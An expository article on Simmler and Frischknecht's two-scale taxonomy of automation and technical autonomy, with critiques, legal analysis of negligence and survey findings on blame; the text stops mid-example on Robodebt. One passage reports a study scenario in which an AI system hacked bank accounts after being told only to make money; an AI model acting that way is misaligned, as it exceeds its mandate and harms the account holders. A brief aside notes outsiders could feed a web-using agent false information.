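# Simmler and Frischknecht's taxonomy of human–machine collaboration

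## Why the authors separated automation from autonomy

Human–machine collaboration is work that a person and a machine do together, such as a pilot flying with an autopilot or a physician using a program to help make a diagnosis. Researchers have graded such arrangements for decades, usually by how much of the work the machine does. In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (2020), the criminal lawyer Monika Simmler and the management researcher Ruth Frischknecht, both of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, proposed two scales instead of one, each with five levels. Automation, in their sense, is how far the machine rather than the human controls how the shared task is carried out. Technical autonomy is how independent, unpredictable and untraceable the machine's behavior is.

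*AI & Society* published the paper online in July 2020, as an "Open Forum" article, and in print the following year. Simmler and Frischknecht wrote for people who must make decisions about technology they did not build and may not understand. A manager introducing a diagnostic program in a hospital has to foresee what it will change there, a lawyer has to work out who answers for a wrong diagnosis, and an official has to decide how closely anyone should monitor the program. Simmler and Frischknecht thought existing classifications of automation mostly served information systems specialists who wanted to optimise a design. They wanted a tool that people with little or no technical training could use, and they conceded that reducing the whole matter to two dimensions might look "bold".

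Simmler and Frischknecht's scales classify socio-technical systems, in which people and technical components together fulfil a lasting function. The smallest such system has one human and one machine. Most involve many devices and whole organisations, but they hold that analysing any of these systems is fundamentally analysing a human–machine collaboration. They require the function to last because any single act a machine performs, such as applying the brakes once, is done by the machine alone and so counts as fully automated. Degrees of automation appear only in the whole job over time, such as driving the car or diagnosing a hospital's patients.

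### Who does what

The taxonomy draws on older research in human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how operators and computers share the remote control of undersea vehicles, and distinguished ten levels of automation. Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that the levels came from assigning each of a few functions ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to the human or the computer, so each level describes only how the two divide the labour.

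Mica Endsley, writing in 1987 about expert systems for aircraft cockpits, used only four levels of automation. Simmler and Frischknecht adopted these for their own automation scale because they found them concise and easy to follow, and added one more from the German sociologist Johannes Weyer. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens asked which functions designers should automate, and to what extent. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. A radar system might collect and sort its data with hardly any human help but leave the choice of action entirely to the operator.

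Human-factors researchers care about these divisions because people perform badly when a machine leaves them too little to do. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilot did not notice the failure. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered. They also tested ten levels of automation with thirty university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before they reached a deadline at its centre. The students dealt with more boxes when the computer only helped carry out their choices than when they did everything by hand. They also did better with that limited help than when the computer helped devise the strategy.

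The division of labour matters a good deal by itself, and Simmler and Frischknecht do not dispute this. But Kaber and Endsley's ten levels distinguish systems only by whether the human, the computer or both monitor the situation, generate options, select one and implement it. A computer that follows fixed rules and a computer that has learned its rules from data would stand at the same level if they took over the same functions. That may be harmless for an engineer who wants to keep an operator alert, but a court that has to reconstruct why the computer selected a fatal option needs to know which kind of computer it was.

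### How free the machine is

Sociologists of technology and computer ethicists asked whether and in what sense a machine can act. In 2002 the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer answered by distinguishing three levels of agency, or the capacity to act. The lowest is causality, the capacity to bring about a change. A cash machine has it as much as a bank clerk does, since both hand over money. The middle level is contingency, the capacity to act otherwise. A clerk can respond to a customer who suddenly wants smaller notes, but a simple cash machine cannot. The highest level is intentionality, which means acting for reasons. On this view, some machines have more agency than others.

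Rammert (2008) developed the idea in *Where the action is* by asking who is really flying an Airbus that takes 240 tourists to Tenerife. He answered that people, machines and programs share the many actions that make up the flight. He also graded technical objects from "passive" to "co-operative", using brakes as examples. A plain mechanical brake is a passive tool. A brake on a high-speed train is "pro-active" because it monitors conditions and starts to act by itself. Brakes on different wheels that communicate with one another form a co-operative system. Rammert added that describing the lowest two or three levels in terms of agency has no advantage over using the ordinary language of mechanics.

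Rammert's brakes also show why Simmler and Frischknecht could not simply adopt a scale of this kind, which combines two different changes in a single measure of agency. A train brake that starts by itself takes over something the driver used to do. If the brakes then begin to exchange information, their behaviour becomes harder to foresee, but the driver's share of the work need not change.

In a 2004 paper on the morality of artificial agents, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent must be interactive (it and its environment act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without a prompt from outside) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Simmler and Frischknecht instead treat adaptability as a component of autonomy, along with an advanced form of interactivity that they call openness. Their concept of autonomy is therefore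 broader than Floridi and Sanders's.

Autonomy in this taxonomy is a much weaker notion than the philosophical one. In Kant's moral philosophy, an autonomous being gives itself the law by which it acts, and Simmler and Frischknecht do not suggest that any machine does this. They assume that humans are autonomous to a degree no technology can reach, and they grade only the machine's independence. The grade depends partly on whether the people around the machine can follow what it does.

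Simmler and Frischknecht object to the literature on agency mainly on practical grounds. Some writers listed the abilities of advanced machines without explaining how those abilities relate to one another or how much each contributes to autonomy. Others ranked agency by degree but gave no simple way to assess a particular system from its concrete features.

### One word for two properties

Simmler and Frischknecht also found that people used "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably, or put both on a single scale. Their example is the five-level scale for cars, numbered 0 to 4, that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set out in its 2013 *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. They describe it as running from "no automation" to "autonomous", which implies that autonomy is just the highest form of automation.

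That description is a paraphrase. NHTSA's name for level 4 is "Full Self-Driving Automation", and it used "autonomous", in quotation marks, as another word for self-driving. The description is still fair in substance, because the levels depend on what the driver still has to do. At level 2, the driver may take hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals but must keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver no longer has to watch constantly but must be available to take over after a comfortable interval. At level 4, the driver enters a destination and need not be available at any point in the trip. None of these definitions concerns how the software turns sensor data into steering.

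Simmler and Frischknecht point out that two cars at level 4 can differ greatly in autonomy even though both are fully automated, since neither needs a human to drive it. One might follow a program in which the same information always produces the same manoeuvre, while the other learns from experience, changes its behaviour accordingly and exchanges data with other systems. After a crash, an investigator could in principle rerun the first car's program and get the same result. For the second car, the investigator would also need to know what it had learned by then and what other systems had sent it.

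The American scale fits the opposite case no better. NHTSA placed a car at level 0 if it received radio data from nearby vehicles but used the data only to warn its driver. That placement is right on a scale of automation, because the car controls nothing. Yet its input comes from sources that neither its driver nor its manufacturer fully controls, and Simmler and Frischknecht count this kind of openness as one of the features that contribute to autonomy.

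Several sources from different years mixed the terms "automation" and "autonomy". On a later web page, *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, NHTSA listed six levels and still put "fully autonomous" cars at the end of "The Road to Full Automation". In *Automation in Aviation*, Gawron (2019) reproduces a version of a ten-level list from Parasuraman and his co-authors, in which the computer at the top level "acts autonomously, ignoring the human". Even specialists surveying the field switched between the words. In *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years*, Vagia, Transeth and Fjerdingen (2015) say they will review "levels of autonomy", then say in the next sentence that they aim to compare taxonomies of "levels of automation".

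Marijn Janssen and George Kuk, writing about algorithms in government in 2016, had already combined automation with a second variable, complexity. They assumed that a more complex system is more opaque. Simmler and Frischknecht respond that complexity is a consequence of advanced technology and not necessarily a core element of the collaboration. They argue this rather briefly, but their alternative, autonomy, has a practical advantage for their intended readers. A hospital manager can hardly measure a program's complexity but can at least ask whether anyone can trace how it gets from symptoms to a diagnosis.

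### How they built the scales

Simmler and Frischknecht began with a literature search of what they call the most common databases, using terms such as "technology", "classification" and "taxonomy", and built on existing schemes wherever they could. They do not name the databases or say how many works they found, so another researcher could not repeat the search exactly. They then worked from the results in three steps.

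Simmler and Frischknecht first looked for parameters that significantly shape the collaboration and clearly bring out differences between the human and the technical components. They chose automation and technical autonomy, and argue that only the two together capture the core of a collaboration. They then placed each parameter on a continuum from "none" to "all" and derived the levels from the points where something significant changes. Finally, they checked whether the result was clear, comprehensible and practicable for people without technical expertise.

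Simmler and Frischknecht start a new level where the machine takes on a new task or capability, but they consider above all whether people would perceive the system differently and attribute responsibility differently. They therefore separate a machine that acts and then informs a human from one that acts and informs nobody, although both may carry out the same operation. A person who knows what the machine did is in a different position from a person who does not.

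Simmler and Frischknecht were not alone in thinking that responsibility should determine how the levels are divided. In *A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation*, Myhre, Hellandsvik and Petersen describe the difficulties people have using the older models, then base a new definition on responsibility. Simmler and Frischknecht, who do not cite that paper, add the second axis and suggest that perceptions of responsibility depend on the machine's inner workings as well as on the human's remaining role.

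Simmler and Frischknecht drew the levels of their 2020 scales where they expected perceptions to shift, but their article contains no data on whether those shifts occur. They report a literature review and their own reasoning. They write that they "validated" the levels for clarity and practicability, but they describe no test in which managers or lawyers tried to place real systems on the scales, and no comparison of how far two users would agree. They suggest further research on whether the levels actually affect social and psychological perception, a question that later experiments took up in part.

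## The two scales and how a system is placed on them

### Five levels of automation

Simmler and Frischknecht's automation scale ranks systems by who holds "situational executive control", roughly who chooses the next action and who can stop it. The human gives up one thing at each step up the scale.

| Level | What the machine does | What the human can still do | What the human has lost since the level below |
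|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offers decisions | Suggests options | Choose one and act on it | – |
| 2. Executes with approval | Picks one option and carries it out if the human agrees | Approve or reject | The choice among options |
| 3. Executes unless vetoed | Picks one option and carries it out unless the human objects | Veto | Consent in advance |
| 4. Executes, then informs | Acts and reports afterwards | Know what happened | The power to stop the action |
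| 5. Executes without informing | Acts and reports nothing | Nothing | Knowledge of what happened |

One of Simmler and Frischknecht's examples is a program that helps a physician diagnose patients. They describe one version that suggests diagnoses when someone enters symptoms, and another that settles on a single diagnosis and orders the medication. The versions in between follow from their definitions. At level 1, the program lists several possible diagnoses and the physician picks one. At level 2, it shows only its top-ranked diagnosis and treatment, which the physician can still refuse, but without seeing the alternatives.

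Levels 2 and 3 differ in what the program does when the physician does not respond. If an emergency calls the physician away before he or she answers, a level 2 program does nothing, while a level 3 program orders the drug. At level 4 the physician cannot prevent the order but is notified of it, and so can call the pharmacy or watch the patient for side effects. A level 5 program orders the drug without notifying anyone.

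Simmler and Frischknecht took levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 from Endsley and level 4 from Weyer. Most taxonomies also have a level for purely manual work. Gawron describes a 1995 version of Endsley's scale, by Endsley and E. O. Kiris, that begins with "none", in which the human decides and acts and the system does nothing. Simmler and Frischknecht left this level out because they wanted to classify only human–machine collaboration.

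Their lowest level, however, requires the machine to suggest something, so a machine that helps without making suggestions has no obvious place. When the computer in Kaber and Endsley's experiment only helped carry out the students' own choices, it neither offered options nor proposed anything for them to approve.

The scale is also coarser at the top than some older ones. The ten-level list that Gawron reproduces has separate levels for a computer that always reports its actions, one that reports only when asked, and one that reports only if it decides to. Simmler and Frischknecht distinguish only between informing and not informing. A prescribing program that writes its orders into a log that physicians rarely open would probably belong at level 5, although the log would be very useful for reconstructing a mistake. The older list also gives the human a limited time to veto. Simmler and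 Frischknecht's scale has no time limit, so a pilot with two seconds to object and a manager with two days are both at level 3.

### Four questions about autonomy

Simmler and Frischknecht built their scale of technical autonomy from the four properties they considered most important in the literature. A user places a machine on the scale by answering one yes/no question about each property.

The non-transparency question is whether a user or observer can trace how the system gets from input to output, and the indetermination question is whether the same input always leads to the same output. A "no" to either means more autonomy. The adaptability question is whether the system can learn from its experience, and the openness question is whether it can extend its original input by cooperating with other systems or gathering data flexibly. A "yes" to either of these means more autonomy.

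Simmler and Frischknecht included traceability and certainty of output because they regard both as crucial for human control. Learning matters because it lets a machine go beyond the knowledge its programmers put in and change how it responds. Openness makes a machine's behavior harder to predict, since nobody knows in advance which other systems it will interact with or where it will get its data. Several cooperating programs may also solve problems none could solve alone, by coordinating in ways no programmer specified.

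The five levels add these properties one at a time, always in the same order.

| Level | Traceable? | Same input, same output? | Learns? | Extends its input? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic | Yes | Yes | No | No | A simple calculator |
| 2. Non-transparent | No | Yes | No | No | A program that weighs several factors in a way its operator cannot fully trace |
| 3. Indetermined | No | No | No | No | A program with a deliberate chance factor |
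| 4. Adaptable | No | No | Yes | No | A system that uses a machine-learning algorithm |
| 5. Open | No | No | Yes | Yes | A learning system connected to an internet database that supplies new learning data |

Simmler and Frischknecht give a second example of level 3, a program linked to a specific outside variable whose value the programmers did not know. The program is not a level 5 system because its source is fixed in advance, while a level 5 system's sources are neither fixed nor limited beforehand. Output also varies at level 4, where learning changes the procedure itself, possibly permanently, whereas a chance factor at level 3 changes only the results of a fixed procedure.

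### "Determined" and "deterministic"

The scale relies on a distinction between "determined" and "deterministic" that ordinary English hardly makes. In Simmler and Frischknecht's usage, a determined system always gives the same output for the same input. A deterministic system does too, but all the steps in between are also specified and transparent. The level 2 program is therefore determined but not deterministic, because its weightings are hidden.

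Simmler and Frischknecht credit this account of deterministic systems to a 2017 chapter by Wulf Loh and Janina Loh. Janina Loh repeated the distinction in somewhat different terms in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2018), which describes a deterministic algorithm as one that gets from the same input to the same output through the same intermediate steps. This excludes, for example, a sorting program that chooses its starting points at random, because it produces the same sorted list every time but by different routes. The definition does not require that anyone be able to follow the steps.

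The two usages classify neural networks differently. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Once its weights are fixed, a network can perform the same calculations whenever it receives the same input, so it is deterministic in Loh's sense. For Simmler and Frischknecht it is only determined, because no physician could find a reason for a diagnosis in those calculations. Computer scientists generally use "deterministic" much as Loh does and could easily misread level 1.

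Loh also ranked machines in the same order as the scale's first three levels, but did so to assess how far a machine could count as a responsible agent. Loh suggested treating machines that run mainly on deterministic algorithms as little more than tools. Machines with determined but not deterministic algorithms would rank above these, and machines with non-determined algorithms higher still.

### Why the two scales vary independently

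Each scale has five levels, giving 25 possible combinations. A diagnostic program can change level on one scale without changing level on the other. Simmler and Frischknecht contrast a limited program, which has a restricted dataset and clearly defined variables and algorithms (autonomy level 1), with an open one, which obtains data from networks and learns from earlier diagnoses (autonomy level 5). Both programs are at automation level 1 if they only suggest diagnoses and at automation level 5 if they order medication without telling anyone, but neither program's autonomy level changes.

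The two mixed cases would worry a hospital for different reasons. When the limited program orders drugs by itself, the physician has no say, but a reviewer could check its rules line by line. The physician keeps the decision when the learning program only gives advice, but may be unable to find out why its advice has changed since last week. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of research on human–machine teams, still calls autonomy "a higher level of automation", in which a system operates without human intervention. By that definition, the limited program that orders drugs would be autonomous and the learning program that gives advice would not.

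Automation level 4 and transparency both concern what the human knows, but level 4 only requires a program to report which drug it ordered. Transparency, which is part of the autonomy scale, concerns whether anyone can trace why the program chose that drug. A program could report every order accurately while its reasons remained untraceable.

Simmler and Frischknecht describe two self-driving cars that are both at automation level 5 and differ only in autonomy. The car with the fixed program could be at autonomy level 1 or 2, because Simmler and Frischknecht do not say whether anyone could trace its processing. The car that learns and exchanges data with other systems is at level 5. In 2018, Loh thought that actual driving systems could not learn and that their autonomy was strictly limited, for good reasons, which would put them nearer the bottom of the autonomy scale.

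The cars' automation level is less certain than Simmler and Frischknecht suggest. If a screen shows the passengers each manoeuvre after a car has made it, the car is at level 4, which the taxonomy defines as acting and then informing the human. If a control room receives these reports while the passengers see nothing, the level depends on whether "the human" means the passengers or the control room staff.

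### Sixteen combinations, five levels

A machine's level on the autonomy scale depends on which of four properties it has. There are 16 possible combinations, but the scale has names for only five, so a machine with any of the other eleven has no level. If 1 means a machine has a property and 0 means it lacks it, in the order non-transparency, indetermination, adaptability, openness, the five levels are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111.

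The scale would still cover every real machine if every indetermined system were non-transparent, every learning system indetermined, and every open system a learning one. Simmler and Frischknecht argue for only part of this. They hold that nobody can completely determine or track a system once it can learn, because its input and its route to an output may change. If they are right, six of the eleven unnamed sets cannot occur, namely those in which a system learns but is transparent, determined or both. Of the remaining five, one describes a closed system that is indetermined but transparent (0100), and four describe open systems that do not learn.

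Even their argument about learning has exceptions. For example, a program might predict delivery times from a running average of past deliveries. It learns from experience, and its answer to the same question changes over time, but anyone with the list of deliveries can check the answer on a calculator.

The three test cases that follow are an independent analysis that applies Simmler and Frischknecht's published definitions to systems they did not discuss.

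Suppose a city allots places at a popular school by a computer lottery and publishes the rules, the list of applicants and the random numbers. The same list would produce different winners on another day, so the system is indetermined. It is transparent because any parent can follow how the numbers led to the result. It does not learn or gather data. The lottery is coded 0100 and fits no level, because level 1 requires a determined system and level 3 a non-transparent one.

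Simmler and Frischknecht value transparency because it makes a system's actions easier to track and reconstruct. Parents can do both after the lottery draw, even though they could not have predicted the result, so the lottery is transparent in this sense. A defender of the scale could object that nobody can trace why a particular random number came up. But by that standard every system with a chance factor would be non-transparent by definition, and a "no" to the second question would settle the first.

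The defender could instead count the random numbers as part of the input, which would make the lottery as deterministic as a calculator. The level would then depend on where the user draws the boundary of the system, and Simmler and Frischknecht give no rule for drawing it. Their second example for level 3, a currency converter that fetches the day's exchange rate, has the same difficulty. It relies on a specific outside variable that its programmers could not know, but anyone can check its arithmetic.

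Suppose a company trains a neural network on chest X-rays and then freezes its weights, so that the same image always gets the same result. The radiologist cannot trace how the network reaches that result. The network does not learn in use, and it receives only the images that the hospital supplies. The set is 1000, which is level 2.

This network belongs at level 2, but users who go by the example for level 4 may well place it there instead. The example is a system "drawing upon a machine learning algorithm", and the company used machine learning to make the network. The fuller description of level 4 supports the lower placement, since it concerns systems that can change the basis of their own behaviour. The question about learning would be less likely to mislead if it specified learning during use.

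Periodic retraining makes the network harder to place. If the company retrains it every few months on images from its customers, the network stays the same between updates, but the same image may get different results over several years. Simmler and Frischknecht describe adaptation as something a machine does without human intervention, which favours leaving the network at level 2. To the radiologist, however, it may look much like a program that learns.

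A language-model agent is a text-generating model that uses tools, such as web search, to carry out tasks. Suppose the agent picks each word partly by chance, searches the web when it needs information and keeps nothing from one task to the next. Nobody can fully trace how it arrives at an answer, and the same question may get different answers. It is open, because nobody fixed in advance which pages it would read, but it does not learn in use. Its set is 1101. The agent fits neither level 3, which requires a closed system, nor level 5, which requires a learning one.

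Level 4 assumes the same number of properties as this agent has, but not the same ones. A manager who placed the agent at level 4 would watch for behaviour that changes with experience, which this agent cannot show, and might overlook the risk that an outsider could feed it false information through web pages. This gap matters more than the lottery, because agents of this kind have become common since the article appeared. The operator could close it with a small change, by letting the agent save notes on finished tasks and read them later. The agent would then arguably learn from experience, although the model itself stays the same, and it would move to level 5.

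### How far the authors' reply helps

Simmler and Frischknecht anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that all four properties come in degrees and call the yes/no answers a simplification, but defend it as necessary for a practical tool. That is a fair answer to the objection that one network is more opaque than another. It does not resolve the problem with the agent, which would still be open but not learn even if users rated every property from 0 to 10.

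Simmler and Frischknecht also concede that the scale covers only what technology could do when they wrote, and expect that others could easily extend and refine it. The exact number of levels matters less to them than the idea that autonomy is gradual. Someone could add a sixth level for a more advanced machine, but the missing combinations would not belong there, because lotteries are older than computers and the agent lacks a property that every machine at level 4 has.

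Adding a level in the middle would require a ranking that Simmler and Frischknecht have not defended. The agent is open but does not learn, so comparing its autonomy with that of a closed system that learns requires deciding whether openness or learning counts for more. Four properties can be added in 24 different orders, and each order gives a different five-level scale. Simmler and Frischknecht explain why openness makes a learning system even more autonomous, but not why a system should have to learn before its openness counts.

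Simmler and Frischknecht could defend the order of their levels by saying that people perceive machines as more independent at each level, but only experiments could show whether they do. Frischknecht's doctoral thesis, *Technical autonomy in human-machine collaboration* (2022), kept the five levels. It reports effects on people that were clearest for systems described as adaptive, or as both adaptive and open.

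Users can avoid most of the trouble by recording the four answers next to the level, or in place of it where no level fits. This takes no extra work, since they have to answer the questions anyway. A hospital manager can learn what to watch for in the agent from "non-transparent, indetermined, not adaptable, open", but not from a number from 1 to 5.

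## What the taxonomy says about responsibility and oversight

Simmler and Frischknecht discuss only briefly what follows from a system's place on the two scales. More automation leaves people with less control, so whoever runs the system should take more precautions and may become liable if they don't. More autonomy makes the machine's actions harder to trace, so people should monitor it more closely and make sure they can still explain what it does.

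Simmler and Frischknecht connect both axes, automation and autonomy, to responsibility. When a machine takes over control, it changes how acting and deciding are divided between human and machine (the distribution of agency), and they infer that responsibility changes too. They think autonomy has a similar effect, because a lack of explanations creates problems of accountability.

One of the two works Simmler and Frischknecht cite for the step from control to responsibility gives it little support. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people play a modified version of the dictator game, a standard experiment about sharing money, in which either two humans or a human and a machine decided jointly. The kind of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt. The experiment varied the kind of partner but not how much control it had. The result therefore does not refute the premise,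 but the premise needs other evidence.

Simmler and Frischknecht also give no rule for attributing responsibility. They do not say who becomes responsible when the operator's share shrinks, or whether any level should excuse anyone. They leave how the levels affect legal responsibility and punishment to later research. A judge who has placed a program at automation level 4 and autonomy level 2 can use those levels to decide what to ask next, but cannot derive a verdict from them.

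Their demands for explanation and monitoring are also hard to meet at the highest levels of autonomy and automation. Nobody can trace how a machine at autonomy level 5 reached its result, so a hospital that owes an explanation can only test the program, keep records of its output or choose a more transparent program. At automation level 5 the machine reports nothing, so the hospital has to arrange a separate check before anyone can monitor it.

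### Preventing harm and foreseeing it

The scales of automation and autonomy are more useful to a criminal lawyer when read alongside the law of negligence. Automation bears on whether a person could have prevented the harm, and autonomy on whether that person could have foreseen it. This is an interpretation that Simmler and Frischknecht do not make themselves.

Under Article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code, people act negligently if they fail to consider the consequences of their conduct, or disregard them, through a culpable lack of care. The care they owe depends on the circumstances and their personal capabilities. Janneke de Snaijer, writing on surgical robots in Gless and Whalen-Bridge's *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024), adds that a surgeon's duties go no further than the human ability to foresee and influence events.

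De Snaijer uses two surgical robots to show how control affects responsibility. A surgeon steers the da Vinci robot with joysticks and pedals, so its arms count as an extension of the surgeon's hands and the surgeon is fully responsible for how they move. The CARLO robot cuts bone by itself once instructed. The surgeon must watch it and be ready to step in, but is not negligent if even a careful surgeon could not have regained control in time.

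Autonomy is less closely tied to foreseeability. A hospital that cannot trace how a trained network reaches its results can still test it on a thousand old cases and learn how often it is wrong, so it can foresee errors that it cannot explain. Traceability matters more after harm has occurred, when a prosecutor has to show whose mistake caused it.

### One wrong drug in four systems

Suppose a program orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a patient whose chart records a penicillin allergy, and the patient dies. In this example, low automation is level 2, where a physician must approve the order, and high automation is level 5, where no one is told about it. A program with low autonomy (level 1) follows fixed rules, while one with high autonomy (level 5) learns and gathers its own data.

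| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | The physician could have refused the order. Anyone reading the rules could have found the error beforehand. | The physician could have refused the order. Nobody could have predicted that the program would propose it. |
| High automation | The physician could not have stopped the order. Anyone reading the rules could have found the error beforehand. | The physician could not have stopped the order. Nobody could have predicted it, though the hospital could have expected some wrong orders. |

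At low automation, the physician is the obvious person to hold responsible, whichever program the hospital bought. The program's autonomy makes little difference to the physician's position because the danger was recorded in the chart, where the physician could have seen it. Autonomy would matter more if the program had chosen a dose from a pattern in the blood tests that no physician could check, because the physician could still refuse the dose but would have no particular reason to.

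If the fixed program ran at high automation, a prosecutor would look at the people who wrote and tested its rules, and at whoever let it order drugs without review.

The learning program at high automation is the hardest case. Nobody could have predicted or stopped this order, so any fault must lie earlier, in the decision to let such a program prescribe without a check. Under Swiss law, it is already negligent to take on a task one cannot handle properly, and de Snaijer applies this to surgeons who cannot take over when a robot fails. A court might reason similarly about a hospital's managers, but that would extend the principle. The opening chapter of Gless and Whalen-Bridge's collection discusses whether merely exposing people to an unpredictable robot could be criminally negligent. According to the chapter, treating this as a crime might be reasonable when such robots are new, but strict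 licensing and civil compensation would be preferable in the long run.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the hospital's managers were not at fault either, the patient's death would be an example of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no human can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article on learning machines. Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility* that the worry rests on two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. These conditions correspond fairly closely to the taxonomy's two axes. Kiener accepts that AI poses a serious challenge but argues that it creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

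Simmler had worked on the same problem with Markwalder before the taxonomy. Their *Guilty Robots* (2018) distinguished robots that do harm because of faulty programming from robots whose behaviour nobody can trace to a single programming step. For the first kind, they thought the main question would be whether the programmer and the company had managed the risk with due care. They also warned that developers would have to abandon their projects if the law accepted no risk. For the second kind, they asked whether the robot itself might one day be criminally responsible.

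### What 799 students decided

Simmler put the question to 799 students at a Swiss university in a factorial survey, an experiment in which respondents judge short cases whose features vary systematically. The students, about 20 years old on average, filled in paper questionnaires in December 2018, before the taxonomy appeared, though Simmler published the results after it. They read four cases:

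- a derailed train, with five people dead and 15 injured
- a badly parked car that blocked a fire exit and delayed firefighters
- a pregnant woman who died after a hospital misjudged how urgent her case was
- a customer whom a telecom company insulted in its service chat

Each case had four versions. In the first, a human acted without a machine. In the second, a machine assisted but a human remained the main agent. In the third, the machine was in control. In the fourth, the machine was in control and could also learn. Every student saw one case in each version and ticked everyone they considered criminally responsible, with "nobody" as an option.

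Automation had a large effect on whom the students held responsible. When the machine only assisted, 80.5% held the human user responsible, compared with 26.8% when the machine was in control. They mainly held organisations responsible instead. With the machine in control, 48.4% named the software company and 23% the programmer. The share naming the company or institution rose from 22.1% when no machine was involved and it was the human's employer to 40.9% when it had put a machine that could learn to use.

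More culprits were also blamed when a machine was involved. Their average number rose from 1.12 without a machine to 1.63 with an assisting one, then fell to 1.48 and 1.41 in the last two versions. An assisting machine therefore did little to reduce the blame on its user and mostly led to others being blamed as well. Across all four versions, the correlation between version and number of culprits was statistically significant but weak (r = 0.107).

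The ability to learn mattered much less than control. When the machine could learn, the share of students naming the programmer fell from 23% to 14.4% and the share naming the software company from 48.4% to 43.7%, while slightly more students blamed the user. Simmler had hypothesized that learning would strengthen the shift of blame away from the user. Simmler suggested that the students saw programmers as having less control over a machine that learns, but also that the task may have overwhelmed the students and made their choices more arbitrary.

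Few students answered that nobody was responsible. The share was 6.2% with an assisting machine, 10.1% with one in control and 12.2% with one that could learn. No more than 7.2% blamed the machine in any version. Simmler concluded that responsibility had shifted without leaving a gap.

The survey's design limits what its results show about the taxonomy. Simmler varied learning only when the machine was already in control, so the survey has no equivalent of the learning program that merely proposes a drug. The versions also differed in ways other than control. In the second version of the train case, the driver should have watched the autopilot and failed to intervene in time, whereas in the third a programming error caused the crash. The students may have been responding partly to these mistakes. Even so, studies of driving have found a similar pattern. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution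 Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites work by Zhai and colleagues, who found that people attributed less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control.

A newer pair of experiments suggests that the important boundary is between having some power to intervene and having none. For *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), researchers asked 780 people about a fatal mistake by a hospital's AI triage system. Blame for the nurse was very similar whether the nurse had to authorise decisions or could only step in when necessary, but it differed sharply once the nurse was out of the loop. This counts against Simmler and Frischknecht's expectation that people would see approval (level 2) and veto (level 3) differently, at least when assigning blame.

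### What people attribute and what the law should

The students' reluctance to blame machines may not be general, or may not have lasted. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user had only told it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 87 and the AI 47. But rating blame is easier than declaring a machine a criminal, so these scores are not directly comparable with the students' responses.

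If the law does not recognise a machine as a culprit, blame for it must fall on someone else, though not necessarily a company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault as mock jurors in civil cases, and 36% assigned some of it to the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. Its share often moved to the victim or the AI's user, in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers depending on the method of calculation. This shift leaves no gap in responsibility, but it may be quite unfair.

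Surveys of this kind measure whom people want to hold responsible, not who deserves it. Simmler treats the students' answers as an important but non-binding indication for the law. The students blamed people and companies even where the case described no obvious mistake, but criminal punishment in Switzerland requires personal guilt. Companies and institutions received up to 54.8% of all mentions, although Swiss law allows corporate criminal liability only within narrow limits.

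A legislator could respond by widening corporate liability or by explaining better why nobody is criminally responsible for some accidents. The survey doesn't show which response is better. Simmler wanted the law to close gaps where necessary, but feared that the urge to blame someone could lead to arbitrary decisions.

Existing law can also be too hard on the person nearest the machine. Swiss law lets members of a surgical team trust one another to act with care, so each answers mainly for their own work. De Snaijer argues that this principle does not currently cover robots, which leaves surgeons with an unreasonable duty to supervise them. He proposes extending it to robots that a competent authority has certified as safe. Courts would then have to decide how far a surgeon may rely on a robot, based on its record, its certification and its place on the taxonomy's two scales.

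### Low, medium and high tiers

Simmler and Frischknecht come closest to a practical rule when they suggest that managers could use the scales to sort systems into low, medium and high levels of implementation. They offer this as an example for later research. They assume that "a low level of autonomy or automation" would put a system in the low tier, which needs less monitoring and fewer precautions. High values on both axes would put it in the high tier.

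Read literally, the word "or" means that a low value on either axis is enough to reduce the precautions, however high the other value is. Simmler and Frischknecht do not say which levels count as low. If levels 1 and 2 do, and levels 4 and 5 count as high, 16 of the 25 combinations fall into the low tier and four into the high one. The fixed program that orders drugs without telling anyone would be in the low tier. This contradicts their argument that more automation calls for more precautions whatever the level of autonomy. They may have meant "and", but then they do not say where a system with one high and one low value belongs.

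Australia's Robodebt scheme was a system of that kind. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes it as a 2015 budget measure that relied heavily on "income averaging" to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. The method spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, but many recipients did not have steady earnings, as an expert who reported to the commission explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation).

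For example, suppose a student earned A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work and then received benefits for 13 fortnights without earning anything. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have had undeclared income while on benefits.

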